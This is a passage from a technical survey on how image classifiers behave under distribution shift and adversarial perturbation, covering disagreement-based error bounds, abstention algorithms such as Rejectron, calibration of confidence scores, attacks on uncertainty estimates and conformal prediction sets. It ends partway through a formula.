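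The loss causes this by comparing the model's label with the average of the others, although a critic disagrees if even one other label scores higher than the model's. With ten labels, the mistake occurs for any pictures that are between 56% and 100% as common in the old data as in the new. For another surrogate, which Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, the range is 11% to 100%. Unlimited data and a more flexible critic would not fix this, which is what "Bayes inconsistent" means.

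Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's label. In the example, the new surrogate is lowest at p = 37.5% and does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining 62.5% among the other labels. If most of that goes to one label, the critic correctly disagrees with the model.

They also claim to prove that the new surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of labels, but the same example contradicts this. If the critic spread the 62.5% evenly over the nine other labels, each would get 6.9%. The surrogate would be just as low, but the critic would still agree with the model. One step of the proof assumes that the most probable label always has a probability above one half, which is guaranteed only with two labels. A simple repair would be to count the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half. Without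 this change, minimizing the new loss can produce the largest disagreement but is not guaranteed to, so only experiments support using it.

### The same bound under natural shift and under attack

Marchant and colleagues first repeated the natural-shift experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For models with domain-adversarial training, the true error exceeded the bound in 6 cases, down from 13. But when δ was small, both losses gave bounds that failed more often than they should.

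They then attacked the bound itself, using models with standard training. The attack alters a share of the new pictures by up to 4/255 per pixel, looking for changes that make the model wrong while the critic still agrees with it. The critic trains further after each of the attack's 20 steps, so the attack has to defeat a critic that has seen the altered pictures. These are some of the results:

| New data | Pictures attacked | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
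|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected version | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 0% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Satellite images, later years | 0% | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| | 50% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet objects, unfamiliar subtypes (Entity13) | 0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| | 50% | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
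| Office objects, artistic pictures | 0% | 45.7% | 100% | 100% |
| | 50% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |

The attack raised the true error by 16 to 26 points in these cases, but the bounds hardly changed. Across the 17 shifts the paper lists, the bound with the old loss never failed without an attack, but it failed on six shifts when a quarter of the pictures were attacked. With the new loss, it failed on one shift without an attack and on two when a quarter of the pictures were attacked. The paper says the new loss had the fewest failures at every level of attack, but its own figures show that the old loss had fewer on unattacked data. Marchant and colleagues caution against comparing single rows because they ran each attack only once.

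The new loss is safer under attack mainly because its bounds are higher to begin with. Without an attack, they are on average 41 points above the true error, compared with 32 for the old loss. On seven of the 17 shifts, the new bound is 100%, which always holds but provides no information. On frost, the bound holds under attack only because it had a 40-point margin.

An attack undermines the argument that made the assumption plausible. The attacker alters the pictures so that the model mislabels them, while their true labels stay the same. The true labelling is then close to the worst case. The critic cannot easily reveal the errors, because it uses the model's scores, which the attack has pushed towards the wrong label. A bound that held for almost every natural shift therefore needs a new justification if someone may have tampered with the new data.

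Disagreement can also help detect harmful shifts. A shift is probably harmful if a critic disagrees with the model much more on new data than it would on a fresh sample from the source. Marchant and colleagues tested this method on a heart disease dataset with five levels of severity. They scored how well it separates harmful shifts from harmless samples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With ten new patients, the new loss scored 0.908 and the loss by Ginsberg and colleagues scored 0.821. With 50 patients, both scored at least 0.995.

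According to Marchant and colleagues, a 2025 method gives tighter bounds by discounting disagreement where the old and new data overlap. *ODD* (2025), an overlap-aware version of the bound, also adds a term for cases where the correct labels differ between the two sources.

### Refusing to answer where critics disagree

A bound on the error of the whole batch does not show which answers to distrust. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use critics to decide which inputs the model should refuse to classify. Their guarantee holds however the new inputs were produced, whether they are photographs from another hospital or were made by an attacker who knows the model and the algorithm.

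The guarantee assumes that there are two labels and that the true labelling stays the same and belongs to a known class of functions. It depends on the size of the class, as measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries through the origin, d is the number of values that describe an input.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, needs labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs. It works as follows:

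1. Train a model f that makes no mistakes on the training data.
2. Search the class for a critic that agrees with f on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers more than a fraction ε of the batch, refuse every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 requires only an ordinary training program, provided it always finds the function with the fewest errors. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset that labels the training examples as f does and gives the new inputs the opposite labels. It repeats each training example enough times that a single mistake on one outweighs anything a critic could gain by disagreeing with f on the new inputs.

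Few errors remain when the algorithm stops, because the true labelling is itself a possible critic. It belongs to the class and agrees with f on the training data. If f were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs still in the batch, the true labelling would disagree with f on every error, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rosenfeld and Garg have to assume this inequality, but here it follows from the choice of class and from a search that always finds the best critic.

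Learning an interval on a line shows why the learner needs to see the batch. Suppose numbers inside an unknown interval are positive, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. If the batch has 10,000 new numbers and ε is 1%, the learner can refuse to classify the numbers in any gap that contains more than 100 of them, and answer "negative" elsewhere. The true interval fits inside one gap, so at most 100 answers are wrong. Without seeing the batch, the learner could not know which gap an attacker had filled.

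### The bound on errors and the cost of refusals

For n training examples and n new inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a fresh input from Q has at most a 2ε chance of receiving a wrong answer, and a fresh input from P has at most an ε chance of a refusal, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With a million inputs of each kind, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε is 3.4%. The limits are then 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for refusals of inputs like those in training.

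No method can limit refusals on Q in general, because the new data may have nothing in common with the old. But the refusal rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If 10% of the inputs come from a new source and the rest from P, the algorithm refuses at most 13.4% of inputs. If a new camera changes every picture slightly, the distance is 1 and the algorithm may refuse every input.

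The error limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those refused. If the algorithm refuses 90% of the batch, an error rate of 5% could mean that half of its answers are wrong.

The bound is useless for large classes of functions. A linear classifier for 32-by-32 colour pictures has a VC dimension of about 3,073. With a million pictures of each kind, ε is about 60%, and the bound on errors exceeds 100%. A better algorithm would not help much, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates must be at least proportional to √(d/n). Imperfect data also weaken the guarantee. If the best function in the class is wrong on a fraction η of both old and new data, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

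Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters, after training on eight lower-case letters. This version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and refuses those that look clearly new. In the natural test, half of the new letters were capitals. In the adversarial test, half were near-identical copies of a few letters that the model misread, each with one pixel changed slightly. With a suitable threshold, the simplified method kept both errors and needless refusals low in both tests.

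They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.8% in the natural test but 76.8% in the adversarial one. Abstention that works under an ordinary shift may therefore fail against an attacker who repeats a single known mistake. The simplified method's success is weaker evidence, because the theorem does not cover the method and this attacker did not try to evade it.

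Refusals can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method for tasks such as classifying people's gender from photographs, where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces might refuse to classify dark-skinned people far more often. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, or sometimes not using machine learning.

### Easier searches and tests of the whole batch

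Rejectron requires a training program that always finds the function with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard even for simple classes of functions. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) weakens this requirement with an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice. The algorithm first splits the inputs by the label the model gives them. Within each part, it repeatedly trains classifiers to flag inputs that clearly come from the new data, while flagging almost none of the old data, and abstains on the flagged inputs.

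The split is necessary. Suppose the training data are two opposite points on a circle and the new data are another opposite pair. No line through the centre can separate the new pair from the old. But the model gives opposite points different labels, so the split puts one old and one new point in each part, and such a line can separate them.

Kalai and Kanade prove that abstention with these guarantees is exactly as hard as "reliable learning", in which a learner must almost never make one kind of mistake. Reliable learning is probably easier than what Rejectron needs, but it is still hard. An efficient method for reliably learning even conjunctions, which are rules of the form "A and B and not C", would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

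In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner accepts or rejects the new data as a whole. If it accepts, it returns a classifier whose error on the new data is, with high probability, at most ε. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it must accept with high probability. A rejection is therefore evidence that the data have shifted, but a classifier might still have done well on them.

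The main test compares the moments of the training data and the new data, which are the averages of powers and products of the input values, up to some degree k. If the moments match, the learner fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses its sign as the classifier. The method works for classes in which each function fits between two polynomials that are nearly equal on the training data. The squared gap between these polynomials is also a polynomial, so it stays small on the new data when the moments match.

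This test can reject a batch over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) instead removes inputs from regions where new inputs are far more common than the training distribution would allow. This gives a test that tolerates a total variation distance of about ε, and the first efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's predicted labels to decide which inputs to remove, which makes the method exponentially faster for several classes.

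These algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an assumption of this kind is necessary. They convert any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole batches into one that can refuse individual inputs. When the batch learner rejects, it has distinguished the new data from the training data at least weakly, and their method combines many of these weak signals into a reliable one. Without assumptions about the training distribution, testing a batch is therefore as hard as deciding input by input, even for linear classifiers. The difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can request the correct label of any input before it sees the new data.

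### Compared with guarantees inside a ball

None of the abstention results requires a norm or a shift budget. They cover fog, a new hospital, a different mix of road signs and attacks of any size, whereas a perturbation-ball certificate covers these only if every picture changes slightly. They do require that an input's correct label never changes. For example, a red ring around the number 50 means different speeds in Germany and Britain, so the results don't apply to a sign classifier used in both countries.

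These methods remain mostly theoretical because the efficient versions handle linear classifiers, decision trees and logical formulas, on inputs that follow a known, simple distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* extends batch testing to neural networks, but its fastest algorithm is for networks with one hidden layer. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has nearly four trillion moments of degree four. Even so, abstention is spreading to other tasks. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies it to systems that imitate an expert, letting them hand back control when their environment changes.

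## Confidence scores and calibration under attack and under shift

Rejectron refuses an input when two classifiers disagree about it. A simpler system refuses when the model's own confidence is low, so it doesn't need a second classifier or a batch of new data. For example, a car could display a speed limit only when its sign reader's confidence is at least 90%.

Such a system depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and on ranking, meaning that wrong answers get lower confidences than right ones. A model can have either property without the other. The model in the earlier example, which labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidences are useless for picking out mistakes. A model that returns 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

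### Calibration on corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence scores under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements, using 37 million examples, and simulated a shift by randomly replacing some input features.

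They compared ordinary softmax confidence with six alternatives. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on clean labelled data. Dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the probabilities over random draws from those ranges. The last two methods are versions of dropout and SVI that randomise only the last layer, so they need less computation.

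The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) as a percentage. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the shifted test sets exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
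| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | not given | not given | 25.4 |
| Dropout, last layer | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| SVI, last layer | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but much less under severe corruption than under mild. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction.

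A correction fitted to clean data can fail when the inputs change. Suppose a classifier with two labels has a gap of 4 between its scores on clean pictures, which gives a confidence of 98%, while its accuracy is 95%. Dividing the scores by 1.36 brings the confidence down to 95%. Now suppose that in fog the gap shrinks to 3 and accuracy drops to 70%. The corrected confidence is then 90%, which is 20 points too high. Matching the accuracy in fog would take a divisor of 3.54, which can't be determined from the clean data.

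An ensemble can become less confident on unfamiliar pictures without new data because its members tend to make different mistakes. If five networks each have 90% confidence in the same label, the average is 90%. If three classify a foggy speed-limit sign as 30 and two classify it as 80, each still with 90% confidence, the average confidence in 30 is at most (3 × 90% + 2 × 10%) / 5 = 58%. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did well only because they contain more weights. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Ensembles of five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

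Ensembles were not the best method in every test. On the advertising data, their median ECE was slightly higher than an uncorrected model's. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, SVI performed best, although it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits. In a test on bacterial DNA from both familiar and unfamiliar species, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

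### Recalibrating on noisy pictures

If the clean data contain no information about fog, a developer can add artificial shift before recalibrating. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to the labelled pictures used for recalibration. They use ten noise levels, so that accuracy falls in even steps from its normal value to chance. They then fit a standard correction to the noisy pictures and test it on other changes, such as rotation, fog and blur.

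The corrections include temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at about that confidence, while ensuring that a higher original confidence never gets a lower corrected one. The table shows the average ECE over all test changes, as a percentage, for four of the 11 networks.

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature, clean data | Temperature, noisy data | Isotonic, clean data | Isotonic, noisy data |
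|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 20.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 10.1 |

Tomani and colleagues write that noisy data improved every correction, but their table has exceptions, such as VGG19 on ImageNet, where temperature scaling did twice as badly with noisy data as with clean data. Noisy data improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks. It also improved every correction on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects, which are a natural shift.

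On unaltered pictures, temperature scaling with noisy data left ECE about as high as with no correction. A single divisor has to be a compromise between the values that suit clean and shifted data, such as 1.36 and 3.54 in the example above. Isotonic regression can treat the two separately. For example, it could lower a confidence of 98% on clean pictures to 95%, and a confidence of 95% in fog to 70%. In the experiments, it stayed well calibrated on unaltered pictures.

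Correcting confidence scores with isotonic regression works only if the original confidence falls when accuracy does. Yu and colleagues found that strong attacks can instead make a model more confident than it is on clean pictures. Isotonic regression would then give its highest corrected confidences to wrong answers.

### Easily attacked pictures and soft labels

Attacks can still help improve calibration under natural shift. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured the L2 distance an attack had to move each test picture to change its label, then sorted the pictures by this distance into ten equal-sized groups. Accuracy and confidence were both lower in the easily attacked groups, but accuracy dropped more. The network was therefore most overconfident on the pictures that were easiest to attack, while its ECE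 was close to zero on the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

The likely reason is that easily attacked pictures lie near a decision boundary, where the network should be unsure but often isn't. Qin and colleagues therefore teach the network to be less sure of them. They build on label smoothing, which trains on softened labels. With ten classes and a softening of 10%, the true class gets a target of 0.91 instead of 1, and each of the others gets 0.01 instead of 0. Their method chooses a separate softening for each group:

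1. Attack an ordinary network to find how easily each training picture changes label, and sort the pictures into ten groups. Do the same for a separate set of labelled validation pictures.
2. Train the new network on the unaltered training pictures for one pass, starting with ordinary labels.
3. In each validation group, subtract accuracy from average confidence. Lower the target for the true class in the matching training group by a small multiple of the difference, or raise it if the difference is negative.
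4. Return to step 2.

If a group has 85% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the multiple is 0.1, its target falls from 1 to 0.99 after that pass. Sorting the training pictures by confidence would not work, because a network usually fits its training data so closely that its confidence is near 100% on almost every picture.

The table gives the average ECE on corrupted pictures, as a percentage.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corruptions | ImageNet, corruptions |
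|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive softening, one group | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive softening, ten groups | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five, ordinary labels | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble of five, label smoothing | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ensemble of five, adaptive softening of the average | 4.4 | 4.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a single network trained this way was as well calibrated as an ensemble of five ordinary networks and used a fifth of the computation per picture. Most of the gain comes from softening the labels, while sorting by ease of attack accounts for 3.2 of the 10.3 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 of the 3.8 on ImageNet.

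The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, though Qin and colleagues include it in a smaller test on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In that test, ordinary training had an ECE of 18.2%. Temperature scaling lowered this to 14.0%, and the new method lowered it to 14.2%. A version of the new method that repeats the attacks during training, which takes more compute, reached 13.2%. Temperature scaling therefore gives most of the improvement on that dataset, and it requires fitting only one number.

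### Adversarially trained models

The method above uses attacks only to sort the pictures and never trains the network on altered ones. Adversarial training does use altered pictures, and it tends to worsen calibration on unaltered ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of models built to resist attacks, measured this on CIFAR-10. Models trained against L∞ attacks had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for a standard model, and one reached 70%. Most of these models were underconfident. Temperature scaling removed much but not all of the difference.

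These models are plausibly underconfident because they learn confidences suited to attacked pictures, which they get wrong far more often than unaltered ones. Models trained against L2 attacks had less extreme results. Most were also underconfident and worse calibrated than the standard model, but *RobustBench* lists two exceptions. One had a lower ECE than the standard model before temperature scaling (1.41% compared with 3.71%), and the other had a lower ECE after it (1.00% compared with 1.11%).

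Croce and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on corrupted pictures but not their calibration. Underconfidence could look like an advantage on these pictures. If a model is 21 points underconfident and fog lowers its accuracy by 21 points without changing its confidence, it becomes well calibrated by coincidence. It would be underconfident in lighter fog and overconfident in heavier fog.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, seem to reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared 71 adversarially trained models from the same ranking with ordinary versions of the same networks. The adversarially trained models consistently had lower average confidence on wrong answers, which is the paper's measure of overconfidence. This is compatible with the underconfidence that Croce and colleagues found, because lowering all of a model's confidences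 improves this measure even if its confidence in right answers is then too low. Grabinski and colleagues also report a lower ECE for the adversarially trained models. But their ECE figures for the ordinary CIFAR-10 models are far too high for networks that are usually confident and right, so the measurements in RobustBench are a better guide.

Grabinski and colleagues' results on ranking answers by confidence are more useful. On unaltered pictures, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for ordinary and adversarially trained models. Under a gradient-based attack like those used in training, ordinary models were more confident when wrong than when right, while adversarially trained models were still less confident when wrong. Much of this advantage disappeared under an attack that uses random search instead of gradients, and Grabinski and colleagues conclude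 that the adversarially trained models had adapted to the attacks used in training. For corrupted pictures, they report an advantage for adversarially trained models in their results section but no advantage in their discussion, so it is unclear from the paper whether the better ranking carries over to natural variation.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can make a model's confidence scores misleading without changing any of its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrates this with small perturbations that lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal such an attack.

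Suppose a sign reader gets eight of ten signs right and gives its two mistakes the lowest confidence scores. If the car ignores the two readings with the lowest scores, it makes no errors. After the attack, the same two mistakes have the highest scores. The car then ignores two correct readings, and two of the eight it uses are wrong. Its error rate is 25%, compared with 20% if it used every reading.

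To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv sort a model's answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, and average these rates. The average is low if the ranking is perfect and equals the model's overall error rate if the ranking is random. The table shows results for ImageNet models when the attacker had no access to their internals and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

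| Model | Overall error, before and after | Average error over the ranking, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

After the attack, every model's ranking was worse than a random one. The attack harmed the ensemble less than the single ResNet-50, but the ensemble's advantage under natural corruption did not make it secure. Much smaller changes were also harmful. With a limit of 0.005, or just over one step on the usual 256-level scale, the average for a ResNet-50 was 43.7%. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, changes within the same limit made almost all of its most confident 20% of answers wrong.

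Training a model to abstain did not prevent this. Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, the network mentioned earlier that learns when to refuse, on CIFAR-10. One version answered 64.8% of the pictures with an error rate of 0.12%. Under attack, its error rate when answering the same share was 7.96%, compared with 5.17% if it had answered everything. Almost all its mistakes were therefore among the answers it kept, since 64.8% × 7.96% is about 5.16%.

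The attacker needs to know which answers are wrong, or have another model that can guess. But the usual protections against attacks help little. The attack changes no predicted labels, so it does not affect adversarial error, and a certificate that the label stays constant within a ball does not constrain the confidence. Adversarial training did not give significant protection either.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

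Sometimes none of a model's labels is correct, as when a traffic-sign classifier is shown an advertisement. The model should then refuse to choose a label. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tested whether small perturbations can prevent such refusals in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained models on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and showed them photographs of house numbers. They also trained models on MNIST digits and showed them letters. The models refused to label any picture on which their confidence was below 90%.

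The tests covered ensembles and three methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs: DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUQ compares the network's internal features for an image with a typical point for each class. DUE and SNGP end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The perturbations changed each pixel by up to 0.016 (about 4/255) for images of house numbers and up to 0.1 for images of letters.

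| Method | House numbers refused | Refused under attack | Letters refused | Refused under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | 43% | 44% | 26% |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained | 93% | 65% | 60% | 44% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 98% | 78% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 69% | 1% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 80% | 17% |

SNGP rejected 90% of unaltered house numbers but only 2% after the attack. Performance on one dataset also did not reliably predict performance on the other. Under attack, DUE still performed fairly well on house numbers but very poorly on letters. When the limit for house numbers was raised to 0.063, DUQ's rejection rate fell to 4%.

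The ensembles may be less resilient than they look, because Zeng and colleagues attacked them with a single step and the other methods with ten. In their results without an attack, adversarial training raised the share of house-number images that the model rejected from 53% to 93%, but this may not mean that the model got better at detecting unfamiliar images. An underconfident model rejects more images of every kind, including ones it would classify correctly, and the table does not show how many of those were rejected. Croce and colleagues compared confidences on familiar and unfamiliar images directly. Models trained against L∞ attacks distinguished the two less well than standard models, and models trained against L2 attacks did about as well as standard ones.

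### Limiting how far confidence can move

Certified calibration, which Emde and colleagues proposed, bounds how bad a model's calibration can become under attack. A simple version follows from randomised smoothing. Let the confidence of a smoothed classifier be its vote share p, the fraction of noisy copies of a picture that get the winning label. By the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues, an attacker who moves the picture by an L2 distance d can only change p to a value between

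Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose a classifier has a vote share of 0.90 on each of 100 pictures and gets 90 of them right, so its ECE is zero. If d is half of σ, the attacker can lower the vote share to 0.78 or raise it to 0.96, but cannot change any label. The worst the attacker can do is lower it on the 90 right answers and raise it on the 10 wrong ones. The ECE then becomes

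0.9 × (1 − 0.78) + 0.1 × 0.96 = about 0.29

No allowed attack can produce a higher ECE than this one. This is because the ECE is never larger than the average gap between each confidence and its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and this attack makes every gap as large as possible.

The example also shows that the protection is weak, since perfect calibration can turn into an ECE of 29% while every label stays certified. The bound depends on the 90% accuracy measured on labelled pictures. After a natural shift, the limits on each picture's vote share still hold, but the accuracy may be different, so the calibration bound no longer applies.

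### One detector for natural and adversarial errors

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, look for errors of both kinds without relying on a single confidence. They run the classifier on a picture and on a slightly changed version of it, such as its mirror image. If the classifier is right about the picture, its probabilities usually stay about the same. If it is wrong, they often change. The detector measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

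D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities of a label for the original and the changed picture, and the sum runs over all labels. If the probabilities of two labels go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.88 and 0.12, D is 0.002. If they go from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.20 and 0.80, D is 0.58. The detector rejects every picture for which D is above a chosen threshold.

The changed version must keep the meaning of the original. Mirroring works for photographs of animals, but it would turn a sign for a left bend into one for a right bend. A model that reads road signs would need a different change, such as a small shift or zoom.

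On ImageNet, the detector separated attacked pictures from correctly classified ones almost perfectly when the attacker did not know about it. Attacks that produced more confident mistakes badly weakened two competing detectors, one of which used the model's highest probability, but hardly affected this one. It was less effective at finding natural errors, many of which changed little when the picture was mirrored. For natural errors, Bahat and colleagues train a small additional network on the classifier's scores for several changed versions of each picture. They do not recommend this network against attackers, who could fool it too. Even using it only on pictures that have passed the simple detector might let an attacker make the system reject correct answers.

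The main objection to such detectors is that they often fail once the attacker knows how they work. Bahat and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 got past ten detection methods, most of which had worked well against attackers unaware of them. Bahat and colleagues therefore also tested their detector against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Getting past it took changes large enough for a person to see, but they report this only for attacks aimed at one particular wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task and may need a smaller change.

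## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

Split conformal prediction builds prediction sets from a model's confidences, which need not be calibrated. Its coverage guarantee holds for any model, but only if new inputs resemble the labelled examples used to build the sets.

### A threshold from ten scores

The method gives every pair of input and label a nonconformity score, which is high when the label looks wrong for the input. A common score is 1 minus the model's probability for the label. Suppose a developer sets aside ten labelled pictures of road signs, which the model has not trained on, and computes the score of the true label in each. In order, these calibration scores are

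0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.55, 0.72, 0.94

With n calibration scores and a coverage target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a target of 80%, that is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth-smallest score, 0.72. For 90% it is the tenth, 0.94. The prediction set for a new picture contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold:

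| Label | Probability | Score | In the 80% set | In the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Speed limit 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Speed limit 80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.95 | No | No |

A target of 95% would need the eleventh of ten scores. The threshold is then infinite, and every set contains all the labels.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If the new picture is exchangeable with the ten calibration pictures, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any of the 11 possible ranks (assuming no ties). The 80% set contains the true label when that rank is nine or lower, which happens with probability 9/11, or 81.8%.

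Attacks and natural shifts both break exchangeability because they change the new pictures but not the calibration pictures. If fog or an attacker raised every new score by 0.3, the 80% set would contain the true label only when that label's score was at most 0.42 before the increase. Seven of the ten calibration scores are that low, so coverage would be roughly 70%.

### What the coverage figure averages over

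Even without a distribution shift, 90% coverage is an average over both inputs and calibration sets. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population. Its prediction sets could reach 90% coverage by including the correct label for every memorised case and for none of the others.

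Coverage also depends on the calibration set, because an unlucky draw of labelled pictures gives a threshold that is too low. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ImageNet by drawing 1,000 random calibration pictures 1,000 times. With a 90% target, average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the draws gave coverage of at least 90%.

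A two-level guarantee promises coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a share 1 − β of calibration sets. One way to get it is to raise the level of the quantile, meaning the share of calibration scores at or below the threshold, by

√( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and β = 10%, this margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the developer aims for 93.4% coverage instead of 90%. In the ImageNet test, every draw then reached 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 1.8 to 2.7 labels. With an exact binomial calculation, the average set had only 2.0 labels, and 90.4% of draws reached 90% coverage.

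### Sets that withstand attacks

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, credit Gendler and colleagues (2022) with showing that attacks within an L2 ball break the coverage guarantee, and with a repair based on randomised smoothing. If s is a picture's average score over noisy copies, it obeys the same limit as a smoothed classifier's vote share, so an attacker who moves the picture by an L2 distance d can raise s to at most

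Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ)

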